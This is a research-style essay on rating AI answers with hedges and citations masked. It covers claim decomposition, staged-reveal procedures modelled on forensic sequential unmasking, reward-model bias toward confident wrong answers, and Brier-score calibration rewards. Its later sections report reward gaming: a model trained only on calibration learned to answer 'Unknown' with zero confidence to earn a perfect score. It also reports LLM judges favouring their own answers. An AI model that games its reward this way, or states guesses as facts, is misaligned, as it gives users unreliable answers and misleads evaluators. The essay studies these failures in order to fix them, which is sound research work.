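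| Version of the claim | Similarity to the confident sentence |
|---|---|
| Equally confident paraphrase | 0.90 |
| With "probably" | 0.91 |
| With "might" | 0.92 |
| With "but never verified" | 0.73 |

Adding "might" changed the sentence's similarity score less than rewording it did. A tool that accepted everything with a similarity score above 0.85 would therefore pass a sentence that had lost its "may". *MindCopilot* (2026), which tests AI writing assistants, reports the same weakness in its own scoring. Similarity scores tended to be high enough for a sentence like "Vibe coding reduces cognitive load" to be accepted in place of a hedged version.

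Some factual-consistency checkers do respond to hedges, so they would give a masked answer a lower score just because its hedges had been removed. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), a model rewrote 504 scientific papers to sound more or less confident. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the original, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the hesitant ones 0.895. When the researchers left hedges and boosters out of the comparison, the hesitant versions rose to 0.935, so more than half of the gap came from the hedges.

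A better check separates the claim from the speaker's doubt, then compares the masked sentence with the claim alone. The comparison has to run in both directions. "Ibuprofen raises blood pressure in all adults" implies that it may do so in some adults, but the reverse doesn't follow. Checking whether the original claim implies the masked one catches a lost qualifier, and checking the reverse catches an added one.

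### Splitting answers into single claims

Fact-checking tools already mask answers crudely by having a language model split each answer into short claims, which a model or a person then checks separately. FActScore, published in 2023, popularized this approach. A person or model checking the claim "Charles Babbage was a mathematician" doesn't see how fluently or confidently the original paragraph was worded.

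Human raters can also judge answers one claim at a time. Kartáč and colleagues split parts of 400 veterinary answers into 4,986 claims, and veterinary students and professionals judged whether the cited excerpts supported each one. The raters still saw the source titles, so authority cues remained. The researchers replaced the user's question with a short topic because showing the question made the task harder.

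Splitting an answer into separate claims can change what it says. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical answer that told a patient they might be referred to a specialist if the tests were "rare or uncommon". FActScore's method split this into several claims, including "The tests are rare" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". These claims present the condition as a fact and drop it from the advice.

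Huang and colleagues compared three splitting methods, including their own, MedScore. Two annotators checked every claim from three answers, and GPT-4o judged the claims from a full set of 300 answers using its own knowledge:

| Splitting method | Claims from three answers | Claims that lost a condition or modifier | Average share of claims judged true, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 75 | 17 (22.7%) | 32.0% |
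| MedScore | 39 | 4 (10.3%) | 70.5% |
| VeriScore | 10 | 0 | 81.9% |

The answers were the same in every row, yet their score ranged from 32% to 82%. Lost conditions explain only part of this range, since FActScore also produced many claims that nobody could check, such as "I spoke to your doctor". VeriScore had a clean record, but it found no claims in 44 of the 300 answers, and Huang and colleagues left those answers out of its average. The error rates are uncertain because only three answers were checked by hand.

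Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, found the same sensitivity in AI-written biographies. Depending on the splitting method, the average number of claims supported by a biography's text ranged from 20.0 to 42.3. They point out that a factual score counts every unsupported claim against the model, although some of them come from the splitting.

Missing context is a large part of the problem. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024), a follow-up on the same biographies, reports average scores from 33.0% to 61.5%, depending on how the text was split and how much context the checker saw. When the checker saw each short claim together with a fuller version of it, 17% of the verdicts changed, nearly all from false to true. A few changed from true to false, such as "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor", which passed until the added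 context identified the sitcom. Raters who see claims one at a time therefore need names in place of "he" and "the sitcom", or they will reject true claims.

Newer tools are much better. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) reports that the source text supported 99% of the claims its tool, Claimify, extracted. In *TriQua* (2026), Liu, Thoma and Rettinger told their model to keep words like "can" and "may" inside the claim and to put details such as dates and conditions in separate slots. A rater checking "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" could then mark the year as wrong without rejecting the population figure.

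On 200 long answers covering subjects from business to virology, two LLM judges found that the source supported 98.5% and 98.1% of TriQua's claims. The answers contained 10,032 claims, so a little under one claim per answer was unsupported on average. This may be good enough for comparing two models over thousands of answers, but one distorted claim could decide a single comparison between two good answers.

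### Sentences that resist masking

In some answers the doubt is part of the content. Suppose a user describes a sore foot and the model replies, "It's probably a muscle strain, but possibly a stress fracture." Cutting the hedges leaves "It's a muscle strain, but a stress fracture", which makes no sense. A tool that split the reply into separate claims and dropped the hedges would produce two competing diagnoses and mark at least one false, although the original reply was sensible. The interface could instead show "Main answer: muscle strain. Alternative: stress fracture." This hides how sure the model sounded but keeps its ranking of the two diagnoses. The rater can then judge whether the main answer is right and whether the alternative is worth including.

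An answer of "I don't know" can't be masked, because nothing is left once the doubt is removed. Tools that split answers into claims often drop it. TriQua's instructions, for example, exclude statements about what a model can't find, so an answer containing only such a statement yields no claims and no score. A rating interface should show these answers unchanged, under a label such as "declined to answer", and ask whether declining was reasonable for that question. For a mixed reply like "I don't know the exact figure, but it's under 10%", it should ask raters to judge the claim and, separately, whether it was reasonable not to give the exact figure.

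Attributions are harder to sort, and existing tools disagree about them. TriQua treats the attribution as the main fact, so the claim becomes that the source said it. MedScore counts a claim framed as "They said" as badly structured, because the framing makes the underlying claim harder to check. Each approach suits some sentences. In "According to the WHO, smoking causes lung cancer", the World Health Organization lends authority to a claim about smoking, so the tool can hide its name. In "The WHO recommends at least 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week", the recommendation itself is the claim. Hiding the name would leave "An organization recommends", which nobody can check.

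A practical rule is to swap in a different source and see whether the sentence could become false. The claim about smoking would stay true, but the one about the recommendation might not. If the result is unclear, the tool should leave the name visible and log that it did, so the developer can later check whether those claims got better ratings.

Tone is the hardest cue to hide because it isn't confined to any one phrase. Length can also make an answer sound sure. Splitting an answer into claims removes most of the tone, and showing raters the claims one at a time hides the length, but both make it harder to judge how the parts of an explanation fit together.

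### Can anyone still guess how sure the answer was?

The final test is to give people or a program the masked answers and ask how confident the originals sounded. If they do no better than chance, the mask works. For example, if half of 200 masked answers were originally confident and half hesitant, someone guessing at random would get about 100 right, and would get 114 or more right only about 3% of the time.

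A test of masking is too easy if the two original answers differ only by "I think", because cutting the phrase leaves identical sentences. It is more informative to have a model write each answer twice, once confidently and once cautiously, as Hosking and colleagues did, and then mask both versions.

Answers from ordinary use need another safeguard, because the subject alone can reveal the model's confidence. Anyone might guess that a model hedged on the population of a small village but not on the capital of France. The developer should also ask the guessers to predict the model's confidence from the question alone. Only the improvement they get from seeing the masked answer counts as a leak.

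A program will usually be a stricter test of the masking than a person. In *Manufactured Confidence*, a simple classifier perfectly separated hedged from confident sentences using embeddings that barely reflected a "might". Those sentences weren't masked, but the result shows that a program can use very small traces. People are less sensitive, judging by how little the annotators in the study by Belem and colleagues agreed about which texts sounded surer. If a classifier can guess what was masked and human raters can't, the mask is probably good enough for human raters but not for an LLM judge.

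LLM judges tend to favor their own answers even without labels showing who wrote what, so cues can remain after the obvious ones are gone. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tests whether disguising authorship can stop this. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and explained their choices, and then each model judged its own answers against those of the others. The study focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Judges that recognized an answer as their own were more likely to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63.

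Researchers first had another model replace two words in each judge's own explanation with synonyms. The judges then recognized their own work less often and picked the correct rival answer more often. People who compared 500 edited explanations with the originals considered them equally good, so the edits hadn't simply made the judges' answers worse.

Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both would be in the judge's style. The judges recognized their own answers more often than before and favored their own mistakes more, even though the paraphrasing should have removed the remaining clues. The researchers' explanation is that when the styles match, a judge picks the answer it agrees with, which is usually the one it gave.

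Authorship differs from confidence, and people may not behave like these judges, but a similar shift could happen to human raters. A rater who can no longer go by an answer's tone may go by what they already believe, and one who misremembers the Eiffel Tower's opening date as 1899 will then accept the wrong date. Raters of masked answers therefore need the time and tools to look claims up. It would also be wise not to have the LLM judge do the masking. Mahbub and Feng used an outside model for the synonyms to avoid favoring any judge, and the disguise that backfired was the one the judges wrote themselves.

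## Does judging first and seeing the cues later work?

Judging an answer before seeing its cues should protect that first verdict, but probably not the ratings that come afterwards. In the closest experiment so far, irrelevant details influenced people about as much when they came late as when they came at the start. Searches have found no test of judging first with hedges or citations, so the case for it relies on research into persuasion, forensic work and AI advice. That research supports keeping the first verdict as the record of whether the claims are true, and changing it only when the cues give the rater new evidence.

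### The procedure in full

A complete staged reveal adds two safeguards to the basic version, a lock on the first verdicts and a stated reason for every change. It has six steps:

1. The rater reads the masked answer, looks things up, and marks each claim as accurate, inaccurate or "I can't tell".
2. The rater states how sure they are of each verdict, from 0 to 100.
3. The interface locks these content verdicts, so the rater can still see them but can't overwrite them.
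4. The original wording and the links appear. The rater judges whether the wording was as sure as it should have been, and whether each source supports its claim.
5. The rater may enter a revised verdict in a separate field, and has to pick a reason from a short list, such as "the source told me something new", "I misread the claim" or "the wording changed my mind".
6. The rater gives the whole answer a score.

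If the first verdict weren't locked, the developer couldn't tell when the word "definitely" had changed a rater's mind. The confidence rating helps the developer interpret a change, because dropping a guess is less worrying than abandoning a verdict the rater was 95% sure of.

Here are two possible entries in the log for the invented Eiffel Tower reply:

| Claim | Content verdict | Revealed cue | Revised verdict | Reason |
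|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1899. | Accurate, 55% sure | "definitely" | Accurate, 90% sure | The wording changed my mind |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it. | I can't tell | Link to the City of Paris | Accurate, 95% sure | The source told me something new |

The rater became more confident about both claims, but only the link supplied a fact. The date is wrong, and the word "definitely" made a hesitant rater sure of it. Without the rater's reasons, the two changes would look much the same.

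Raters who know they will see the links later might mark every claim "I can't tell" until then. A developer can detect this by including some claims that a quick search would settle and counting how often each rater declines to judge them.

### Why the order should matter

Linne, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential information processing in persuasion*, describe an experiment in which people read the same moderately strong arguments for a traffic construction project. Those who had first heard that the arguments came from a majority found them more convincing than those who had first heard that they came from a minority. The source made no difference when people learned about it only after reading.

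The order matters because people interpret new information in light of what they already expect. Under the older theory that Linne and colleagues build on, a cue distorts how people read content only if the cue comes first and the content is ambiguous. A rater has little to interpret in "The tower opened in 1899", but with a paragraph on why a war began, they have to decide whether the account is fair and whether a missing cause matters. Hiding the cues should therefore help most with explanations and summaries.

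A cue can also influence a verdict without distorting how the rater reads the claim. A rater may understand the date correctly and take "definitely" as a reason to believe it. Delaying the cue only postpones this direct influence until the cue appears. Linne and colleagues assume that people keep updating their judgment as information arrives, and that their final judgment is whatever they think when they stop. On this view, the content verdict is free of both kinds of influence, while the revised verdict is free only of the distorted reading.

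They also expect first impressions to resist change, because fitting new information to an existing view takes less effort than abandoning the view. This would help a rater who judged the content correctly to withstand a misleading "definitely", but it would also make a wrong judgment harder to correct.

An exception may occur when new information contradicts the first impression so sharply that people can't reconcile the two and swing toward the new information instead. Linne and colleagues tested this with 206 people, mostly students, who read four arguments about abolishing cash. The first opposed the idea and the other three were more favorable. Attitudes averaged 4.43 on a 7-point scale when the strongest favorable argument came second, and 3.83 when it came last. With the roles of the arguments reversed, the order made a difference of only 0.12 points. The support is weak, since the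 predicted pattern explained about 2% of the variation in attitudes. If the effect is real, a rater who has marked a date wrong and then sees "definitely" might rate the answer lower than one who saw the word from the start.

### How forensic scientists limit second thoughts

Forensic scientists have worked on whether people should be allowed to revise a first judgment for longer than designers of rating interfaces have. The 2008 letter on sequential unmasking let analysts change their reading of the crime-scene evidence any number of times after seeing the suspect's profile, provided they documented each change. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too loose because documenting a biased change makes the bias visible but doesn't prevent it. They mention an FBI study in which one mistaken identification involved substantial changes that the fingerprint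 examiner made to the first analysis after seeing the suspect's print.

Their alternative, linear sequential unmasking, keeps the order and restricts the changes. They suggest several ways to do this:

- A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or the share of the analysis that an examiner may alter.
- It could let examiners add to the first analysis but not delete anything from it.
- It could have examiners record how confident they are in each part of the first analysis. They could then revise tentative judgments fairly freely, while a change to a confident one would need a blind review by another examiner, or would not be allowed at all.

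The rule based on confidence suits a rating interface best. Raters already state their confidence in step 2, and a rater who was 55% sure should be able to change their mind more easily than one who was 95% sure. A cap on the number of changes makes less sense, because an answer with ten good links might justify ten corrections.

*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) distinguishes information that examiners should never see from information they should see late. A suspect's criminal record has no bearing on whether two fingerprints match, so the laboratory should withhold it. Examiners need the suspect's fingerprint for the comparison, but it can bias how they read a smudged print from the crime scene, so they should see it after they have read that print. By the same logic, a rating interface should never show which model wrote an answer. It should show hedges and citations late, because raters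 need them to judge how well the answer expresses doubt and supports its claims.

The reviewer of a changed verdict should also work blind. Dror describes an April 2024 ruling in which an Oregon court barred the prosecution from telling the jury that a colleague had verified a firearms examiner's conclusions. The colleague had known the conclusions before starting. A second rater who can see the first rater's verdict, or the cue that changed it, would provide equally weak confirmation.

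In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. According to Dror, the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach at least partly because an official inquiry had found that circular reasoning contributed to the error.

The procedure for judging first and seeing the cues later is better developed than the evidence that it reduces errors. In September 2025, the Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC), which works on US forensic standards, approved a request for more research on how case information affects fingerprint examiners. OSAC's *Effects of contextual information during friction ridge examinations* (2025) lists specific recommendations on sequential unmasking among the documents that such research might support.

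### Irrelevant details that arrive late

The studies of AI answers that come closest to a staged reveal don't test one. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), reviewers scored answers in Icelandic on seven criteria and flagged bad sources in the same pass, with all citations visible. The researchers note that the citations may have influenced the scores, but consider this unavoidable because nobody can judge a source without seeing it. That is true of the flags, but the reviewers could have scored any criteria that didn't concern the sources before seeing the citations. Comparing the two orders would have tested a staged reveal directly.

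*Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) reports the kind of comparison that is missing for AI answers, but for criminal risk assessment. Its 308 participants, most with no experience of such work, read about a fictional man imprisoned for raping a colleague. They filled in part of a standard checklist that predicts reoffending from a person's age at release and criminal record. The researchers then told them that the correct result was a below-average risk. Participants then said whether their own assessment was higher than the checklist's, lower or the same.

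One group read only the details the checklist needs. The other two also read details it doesn't use, chosen to make the man seem dangerous, such as his lack of empathy for the victim. They differed only in when they read them:

| When people read the irrelevant details | Participants | Departed from the checklist's result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 106 | 48% |
| Before using the checklist | 99 | 76% |
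| After the checklist's result, before giving their own assessment | 103 | 72% |

Almost everyone who departed from the checklist rated the risk higher. Oberlader and Verschuere report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 21.5 times as likely if the irrelevant details biased people as if they didn't, and about 7.6 times as likely if the later timing gave no protection as if it did. These figures were 22.76 and 6.45 when they stopped collecting data, before they removed a few participants. The evidence against any protection is weaker among people who used the checklist correctly, since the second Bayes factor fell from 7.6 to 2.75 without the 76 people who made mistakes on it.

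The people who got the details late had already worked through the checklist, but they recorded their own assessment only after reading the details. The experiment therefore tests something like the revised verdict, or the overall score in step 6. If the researchers had also asked for an assessment just before the details appeared, those answers should have resembled the answers of the group that never saw the details, because both groups had read the same material up to that point. On this reading, withholding biasing information works until people see it.

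Participants' written explanations support logging reasons. More than half of the people who saw the irrelevant details, early or late, cited them or other specifics of the case to justify a higher rating. Nobody in the group without those details did so. Many people will apparently name the information that influenced them, though raters can't log an influence they don't notice.

The participants may not have thought they were making a mistake, because the researchers didn't tell them to disregard anything and many people would consider a lack of remorse relevant to the risk. But telling them to disregard it might not have helped much. Oberlader and Verschuere cite a 2006 meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues of 48 studies and 8,474 people, which found that inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts even when they were told to ignore it. So asking raters to disregard "definitely"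 is a poor substitute for hiding it.

Masking also does not change a rater's preconceptions. Nearly half of the people who saw only the relevant details still rated the man's risk above the checklist's result, often because they believed that sex offenders generally reoffend at high rates.

### Deciding before seeing AI advice

Several experiments have delayed an AI system's whole recommendation instead of just its wording. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had a similar flavor but fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

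Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think harder, in which they decided first and could then update their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The researchers found no significant differences among the three designs and reported only their combined results, so there is no separate figure for deciding first.

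When the AI system was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the three slower designs. On these questions, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate suggestions, 27% with the slower designs, and 49% with no AI help. The slower designs therefore reversed a little under half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice. Over all the questions, including those where the advice was good, people chose correctly 56% of the time with immediate suggestions and 57% with the slower designs.

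Participants found the slower designs more complex. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, the designs significantly helped only people who enjoy demanding thinking. Rating work is repetitive and often paid by the task, so a staged reveal might do less for raters who want to finish quickly. The lock also can't make anyone think before they fill in step 1.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, ran three preregistered experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI system was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people either could ask for the AI's verdict or saw it automatically. When they could ask, they did so for about a quarter of the pairs, and they were no more accurate overall than with automatic advice. In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and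 could ask for a score of how similar the faces were. The optional score didn't improve accuracy either.

Only the remaining experiment, with 86 people, made everyone decide first. The AI system's verdict appeared only if it contradicted theirs, and they could then switch. The results for all decisions were:

| Final decision | Advice visible from the start | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.3% | 93.2% |
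| Wrong although the advice was right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Wrong after accepting wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Wrong with no advice shown, because person and AI made the same mistake | – | 1.9% |

Both groups did better than people with no advice, but the difference between the two groups (92.3% and 93.2%) wasn't significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude from all three experiments that delaying advice reduces blind acceptance but leads people to reject more good advice. When people decided first, though, they also wrongly rejected good advice less often.

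The fall in accepted bad advice, from 2.1% to 0.9%, also overstates the benefit of deciding first. People who decided first sometimes made the same mistake as the AI system, which then showed them no advice. Adding those cases gives 2.8%, more than the 2.1% for people who saw the advice from the start. On the pairs that the AI system got wrong, people gave significantly more right answers when they saw its verdict immediately. A staged reveal would avoid part of this problem, because the cues appear whether or not the rater agrees with the answer. But a rater who shares the AI system's mistake and sees a confident sentence confirming it is unlikely to notice the error, whatever the wording or links.

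The clearest benefit of judging first appears in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups and analyzed the answers of 218. For each of twelve classroom scenarios, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. One group recorded an answer, read an AI recommendation and then gave a final answer. Another read the recommendation before answering, and the third got no advice.

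Each person saw six good recommendations and six that were misleading but professionally worded. One scenario described a student who seldom spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement and suggested calling on students at random.

| Final answers | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
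| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

With misleading advice, judging first raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, to about the level of people who had no advice. With good advice there was no detectable difference, though the estimate is compatible with a modest loss or a small gain in accuracy. Yan didn't preregister the analysis, and every participant saw the scenarios in the same order. People who judged first also had to produce an answer of their own, so the benefit could come from that effort rather than from the timing of the advice.

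### What carries over to masked answers

In the experiments by Yan and by Kokje and colleagues, people who decided first had not yet seen the AI system's answer. In a staged reveal, raters see the answer's claims from the start, and a wrong date can mislead them even without "definitely" in front of it. The gain from hiding only the cues is therefore likely to be smaller than Yan's 16 points, and may be much smaller.

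An interface could come closer to those experiments by having raters enter their own answer before they see the claim. For example, it would turn "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899" into "When did the Eiffel Tower open?", and the rater would look up the date, enter 1889, and only then see what the AI system wrote. This should work for names, dates and quantities, but it is slow and doesn't suit explanations, where the theory predicts that cues distort a reading most.

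Delaying cues also carries less risk of losing useful information than delaying recommendations does. In the face-matching experiment the advice was right 92.5% of the time, more often than people working alone, so rejecting it generally lowered accuracy. Hedges seem to be much less reliable, and if they shouldn't affect the rating anyway, a rater loses nothing by seeing them late. Citations fall in between, because a good source can settle a claim that the rater couldn't check alone.

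The experiment by Oberlader and Verschuere also resembles a staged reveal because it delayed background details rather than an answer. However, details of a rapist's lack of empathy provoke a much stronger reaction than "probably" or a small numbered link. Late cues might therefore change raters' minds less than those details did. Finding out how much less would require running the experiment on AI answers.

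Judging alone is also hard. In discussing people who check an LLM judge's scores, the essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites research in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. Grading first removes that problem but leaves raters without support, especially when they must reduce a long answer to one number. They also tend to change their criteria as they work through examples. Asking for verdicts on single claims makes step 1 more manageable, and the interface shouldn't display an LLM judge's verdicts until the rater has finished that step.

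### Which verdict to keep

The developer ends up with a content verdict and sometimes a revised one, and has to choose which to use for training. The revised verdict benefits from more information, but the cues may have biased it. A little algebra shows what the choice depends on. Let a be the share of content verdicts that are right, f the share of wrong ones that revision fixes, and b the share of right ones that revision breaks. Revising improves accuracy when

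(1 − a) × f > a × b

If raters' content verdicts are right 80% of the time, revising them after seeing the cues improves accuracy only if it corrects wrong verdicts at more than four times the rate at which it overturns right ones. If revision overturns 5% of the right verdicts, it must correct 20% of the wrong ones just to keep accuracy the same.

Revising first decisions clearly improved accuracy in the face-matching experiment. The published rates imply that people's first decisions were right 88.3% of the time. After seeing contradictory advice, they corrected about half of their wrong decisions and changed only about 1% of their right ones to wrong, which raised their accuracy to 93.2%. The trainee teachers did less well. Misleading advice turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 10.3% of cases, and good advice turned a wrong answer into a correct one in 19.5%. These changes came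 from full recommendations, though, and a hedge gives a rater far less information.

People in the same experiment often kept their first answer. When it was wrong and the AI system correctly contradicted them, they kept it 41% of the time. When it was right and the AI system was wrong, they kept it 84% of the time. A rater's mistake in step 1 may well remain after the cues are revealed, which is a good reason to spend most of the rating time on that step. The list of reasons in step 5 should take only a click, because any extra effort would discourage raters from correcting a wrong verdict.

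Raters' tendency to stick to their first verdict also affects how to read the log. If revealing "definitely" changes only 2% of the locked verdicts, the word could still have changed more in an ordinary interface, because people who have committed themselves are harder to sway. Measuring the full effect of the cues requires a separate group of raters who see the unmasked answer from the start.

The best default is to treat changes differently according to their reason:

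- **Wording.** Keep the content verdict if the rater changed it because of a hedge or a confidence marker. The change is useful as a measure of influence, but the wording told the rater nothing about the world that a check wouldn't reveal more reliably.
- **Evidence.** Accept the revised verdict if the source told the rater something new, as long as the rater opened it. The interface can record whether they did.
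- **Misreading.** Accept the correction if the rater had misunderstood the claim, but send a sample to someone else, since "I misread it" is an easy excuse.

When a rater changes a verdict they were very sure of, a developer can apply the forensic rule and have another rater judge the claim from scratch. If a source prompted the change, the new rater should see the relevant passage, but not the publisher's name or either of the earlier verdicts.

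A developer can test these proposed rules on claims with known answers by calculating f and b separately for each reason. If changes due to wording fix many more verdicts than they break, the developer should start accepting them. That could happen with a model whose hedges closely track its errors.

The overall score in step 6 needs more caution because the rater gives it with every cue in view. Using it to choose between two equally correct answers would bring back the preference for answers without hedges. The judgments from step 4 are a safer way to break such ties, since they at least make the rater check whether the wording fitted the facts and whether the sources supported the claims.

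Developers could also split the work between two raters. The first would judge the masked claims without ever seeing the cues. The second would receive those verdicts with the original answer and judge only its wording and sources, with no earlier verdict of their own to defend. Dror recommends a similar separation in crime laboratories, where the person who collects fingerprints at the scene shouldn't be the one who compares them. Because the second rater couldn't use a source to correct a verdict, the arrangement suits everyday facts better than specialist claims.

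## What do ratings made without hedges teach a model about uncertainty?

Ratings of masked answers teach a model nothing about when to hedge. The model no longer loses points for an honest "probably", but it also gains none for hedging a wrong answer. A developer can still teach it when to hedge by using a formula to score its hidden confidence against the rater's verdict. Experiments with answer keys suggest that this kind of scoring works well on familiar subjects and less well on new ones. No experiment seems to have tried it with masked human verdicts.

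### How reward models score honest doubt

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out the order in which a sound reward model should rank four answers to a question it can handle. From best to worst, they are:

1. a direct correct answer
2. a hedged correct answer
3. a hedged wrong answer
4. a direct wrong answer

Correctness always outweighs wording. A hedge costs something on a correct answer and earns something on a wrong one.

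The researchers tested five reward models on four sets of questions, ranging from grade school math to graduate-level exams. One of the models led RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. Direct answers began with "The answer is", and hedged ones with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

The reward models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged, about 83% of the time on average across the five models and four question sets. On the math questions, the benchmark leader scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 0.7% of the time. The researchers say that all five models favored direct wrong answers, but their detailed results show one exception, a reward model from the research institute AllenAI that favored the hedged version 62.6% of the time on a set of questions with especially plausible wrong answers.

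The reward models also scored the correct answer above a wrong one less often when the correct answer was hedged, by 22.6 percentage points on average. On the math questions, all five models scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time. An AI system trained on such scores is rewarded for stating its guesses as facts.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without retraining anything. Before a reward model computes its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over many hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge, and took the difference between the two averages as the "uncertainty" direction, d (scaled to length 1). For each new answer they subtracted the part of the list that lay along this direction:

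h′ = h − (d · h) d

The reward model then computed its score from h′. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer fell from 22.6 points to about zero. Hedged wrong answers scored higher than direct wrong ones in 44% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the reward model and the question set. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

When an edited reward model had ranked the plain answers correctly, it still tended to score the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one. When it had ranked them wrongly, it scored the hedged version higher in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. So the reward models held some useful information about their own reliability, which their general tendency to score hedged answers lower had hidden.

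The same technique can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked whether the label a reward model scored highest correlated with that model's accuracy. For one reward model, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the model that led the benchmark, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged.

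### What a tie teaches

Masking makes a hedged answer and its direct twin look identical to the rater, so across many ratings they tie:

| Two answers | Sound order | The five reward models | Masked ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, direct or hedged | Direct scores higher | Direct usually higher | Tie |
| Hedged correct against direct wrong | Correct scores higher | Wrong often higher | Correct scores higher |
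| Wrong, direct or hedged | Hedged scores higher | Direct usually higher | Tie |

The middle row is an improvement, because an honest hedge no longer lets a wrong answer win. The drawback, in the bottom row, is that a model that says "I think" before a mistake gets the same rating as one that says "definitely".

A formula shows what the ties do to the trained model. Many training methods penalize a model for drifting away from its starting version. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the result that such training would reach if it ran to its optimum:

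new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If two versions of an answer have the same score, the last factor is the same for both, so training doesn't change their relative probability. A model that hedged a particular wrong answer one time in four before training would still hedge it one time in four afterward. By contrast, if β is 0.1, the score gap of 0.41 in the invented "definitely" example multiplies the odds of the favored version by exp(4.1), or about 60.

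Training on masked ratings leaves a model's hedging habits unchanged, including the bad ones. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged only about a quarter of their wrong answers, and masked ratings would not teach them to hedge more.

This holds only if the reward model also gets masked text when it scores new answers. If it was trained on text without hedges and then scores an answer that contains one, its training ratings don't show how the hedge should affect the score. The effect could then depend on the language model it started from.

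Taking one cue out of the reward may also make others matter more. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with one of the reward models above and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the length penalty changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy. Masking hedges could likewise push a model toward whatever raters can still see, such as length or a fluent style.

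Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has been removed or displaced. They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward and then measuring length, confidence and flattery in the resulting answers. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none was reported with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias.

### Scoring confidence that the rater never saw

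The ties disappear if something other than the rater judges the confidence. The AI system gives an answer and a probability p that it is right. The interface hides p, the rater decides whether the claim is right (1) or wrong (0), and a program computes:

score = 1 − (p − outcome)²

This is the Brier rule, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The last two columns of the table are averages for a model that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time.

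| Stated probability | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average, right 60% of the time | Average, right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.840 | 0.640 | 0.760 | 0.830 |
| 95% | 0.998 | 0.098 | 0.638 | 0.953 |

Each model scores higher when it states its real accuracy. The Eiffel Tower reply would earn 0.098 for giving the wrong opening date with 95% confidence and 0.640 for giving it with 60%, although the rater sees the same sentence and marks it wrong in both cases.

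The result holds for every probability. If a model's answers are right with probability q and it states p, its average score is:

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q. The Brier rule is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by stating its true probability. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so a model that is off by 5 percentage points loses 0.0025 and one that is off by 35 loses about 0.12.

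### Why correctness needs its own reward

The Brier rule has a loophole if a developer uses it alone. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.76 at best, but it can earn a perfect score of 1 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a probability of 0%.

A model rewarded only for calibration can learn to give wrong answers with no confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on math problems. On the easy ones, it got 95% right when they rewarded only correctness and 0.03% right when they rewarded only the Brier score. Near the end of some training runs, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which earns a perfect Brier score because the answer is wrong.

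Adding a point for each right answer fixes this. The best average total is then 1 + q², which rises with accuracy, so the model does best by answering as well as it can and then stating its real chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the same reward without the constant 1, which doesn't affect what the model should do.

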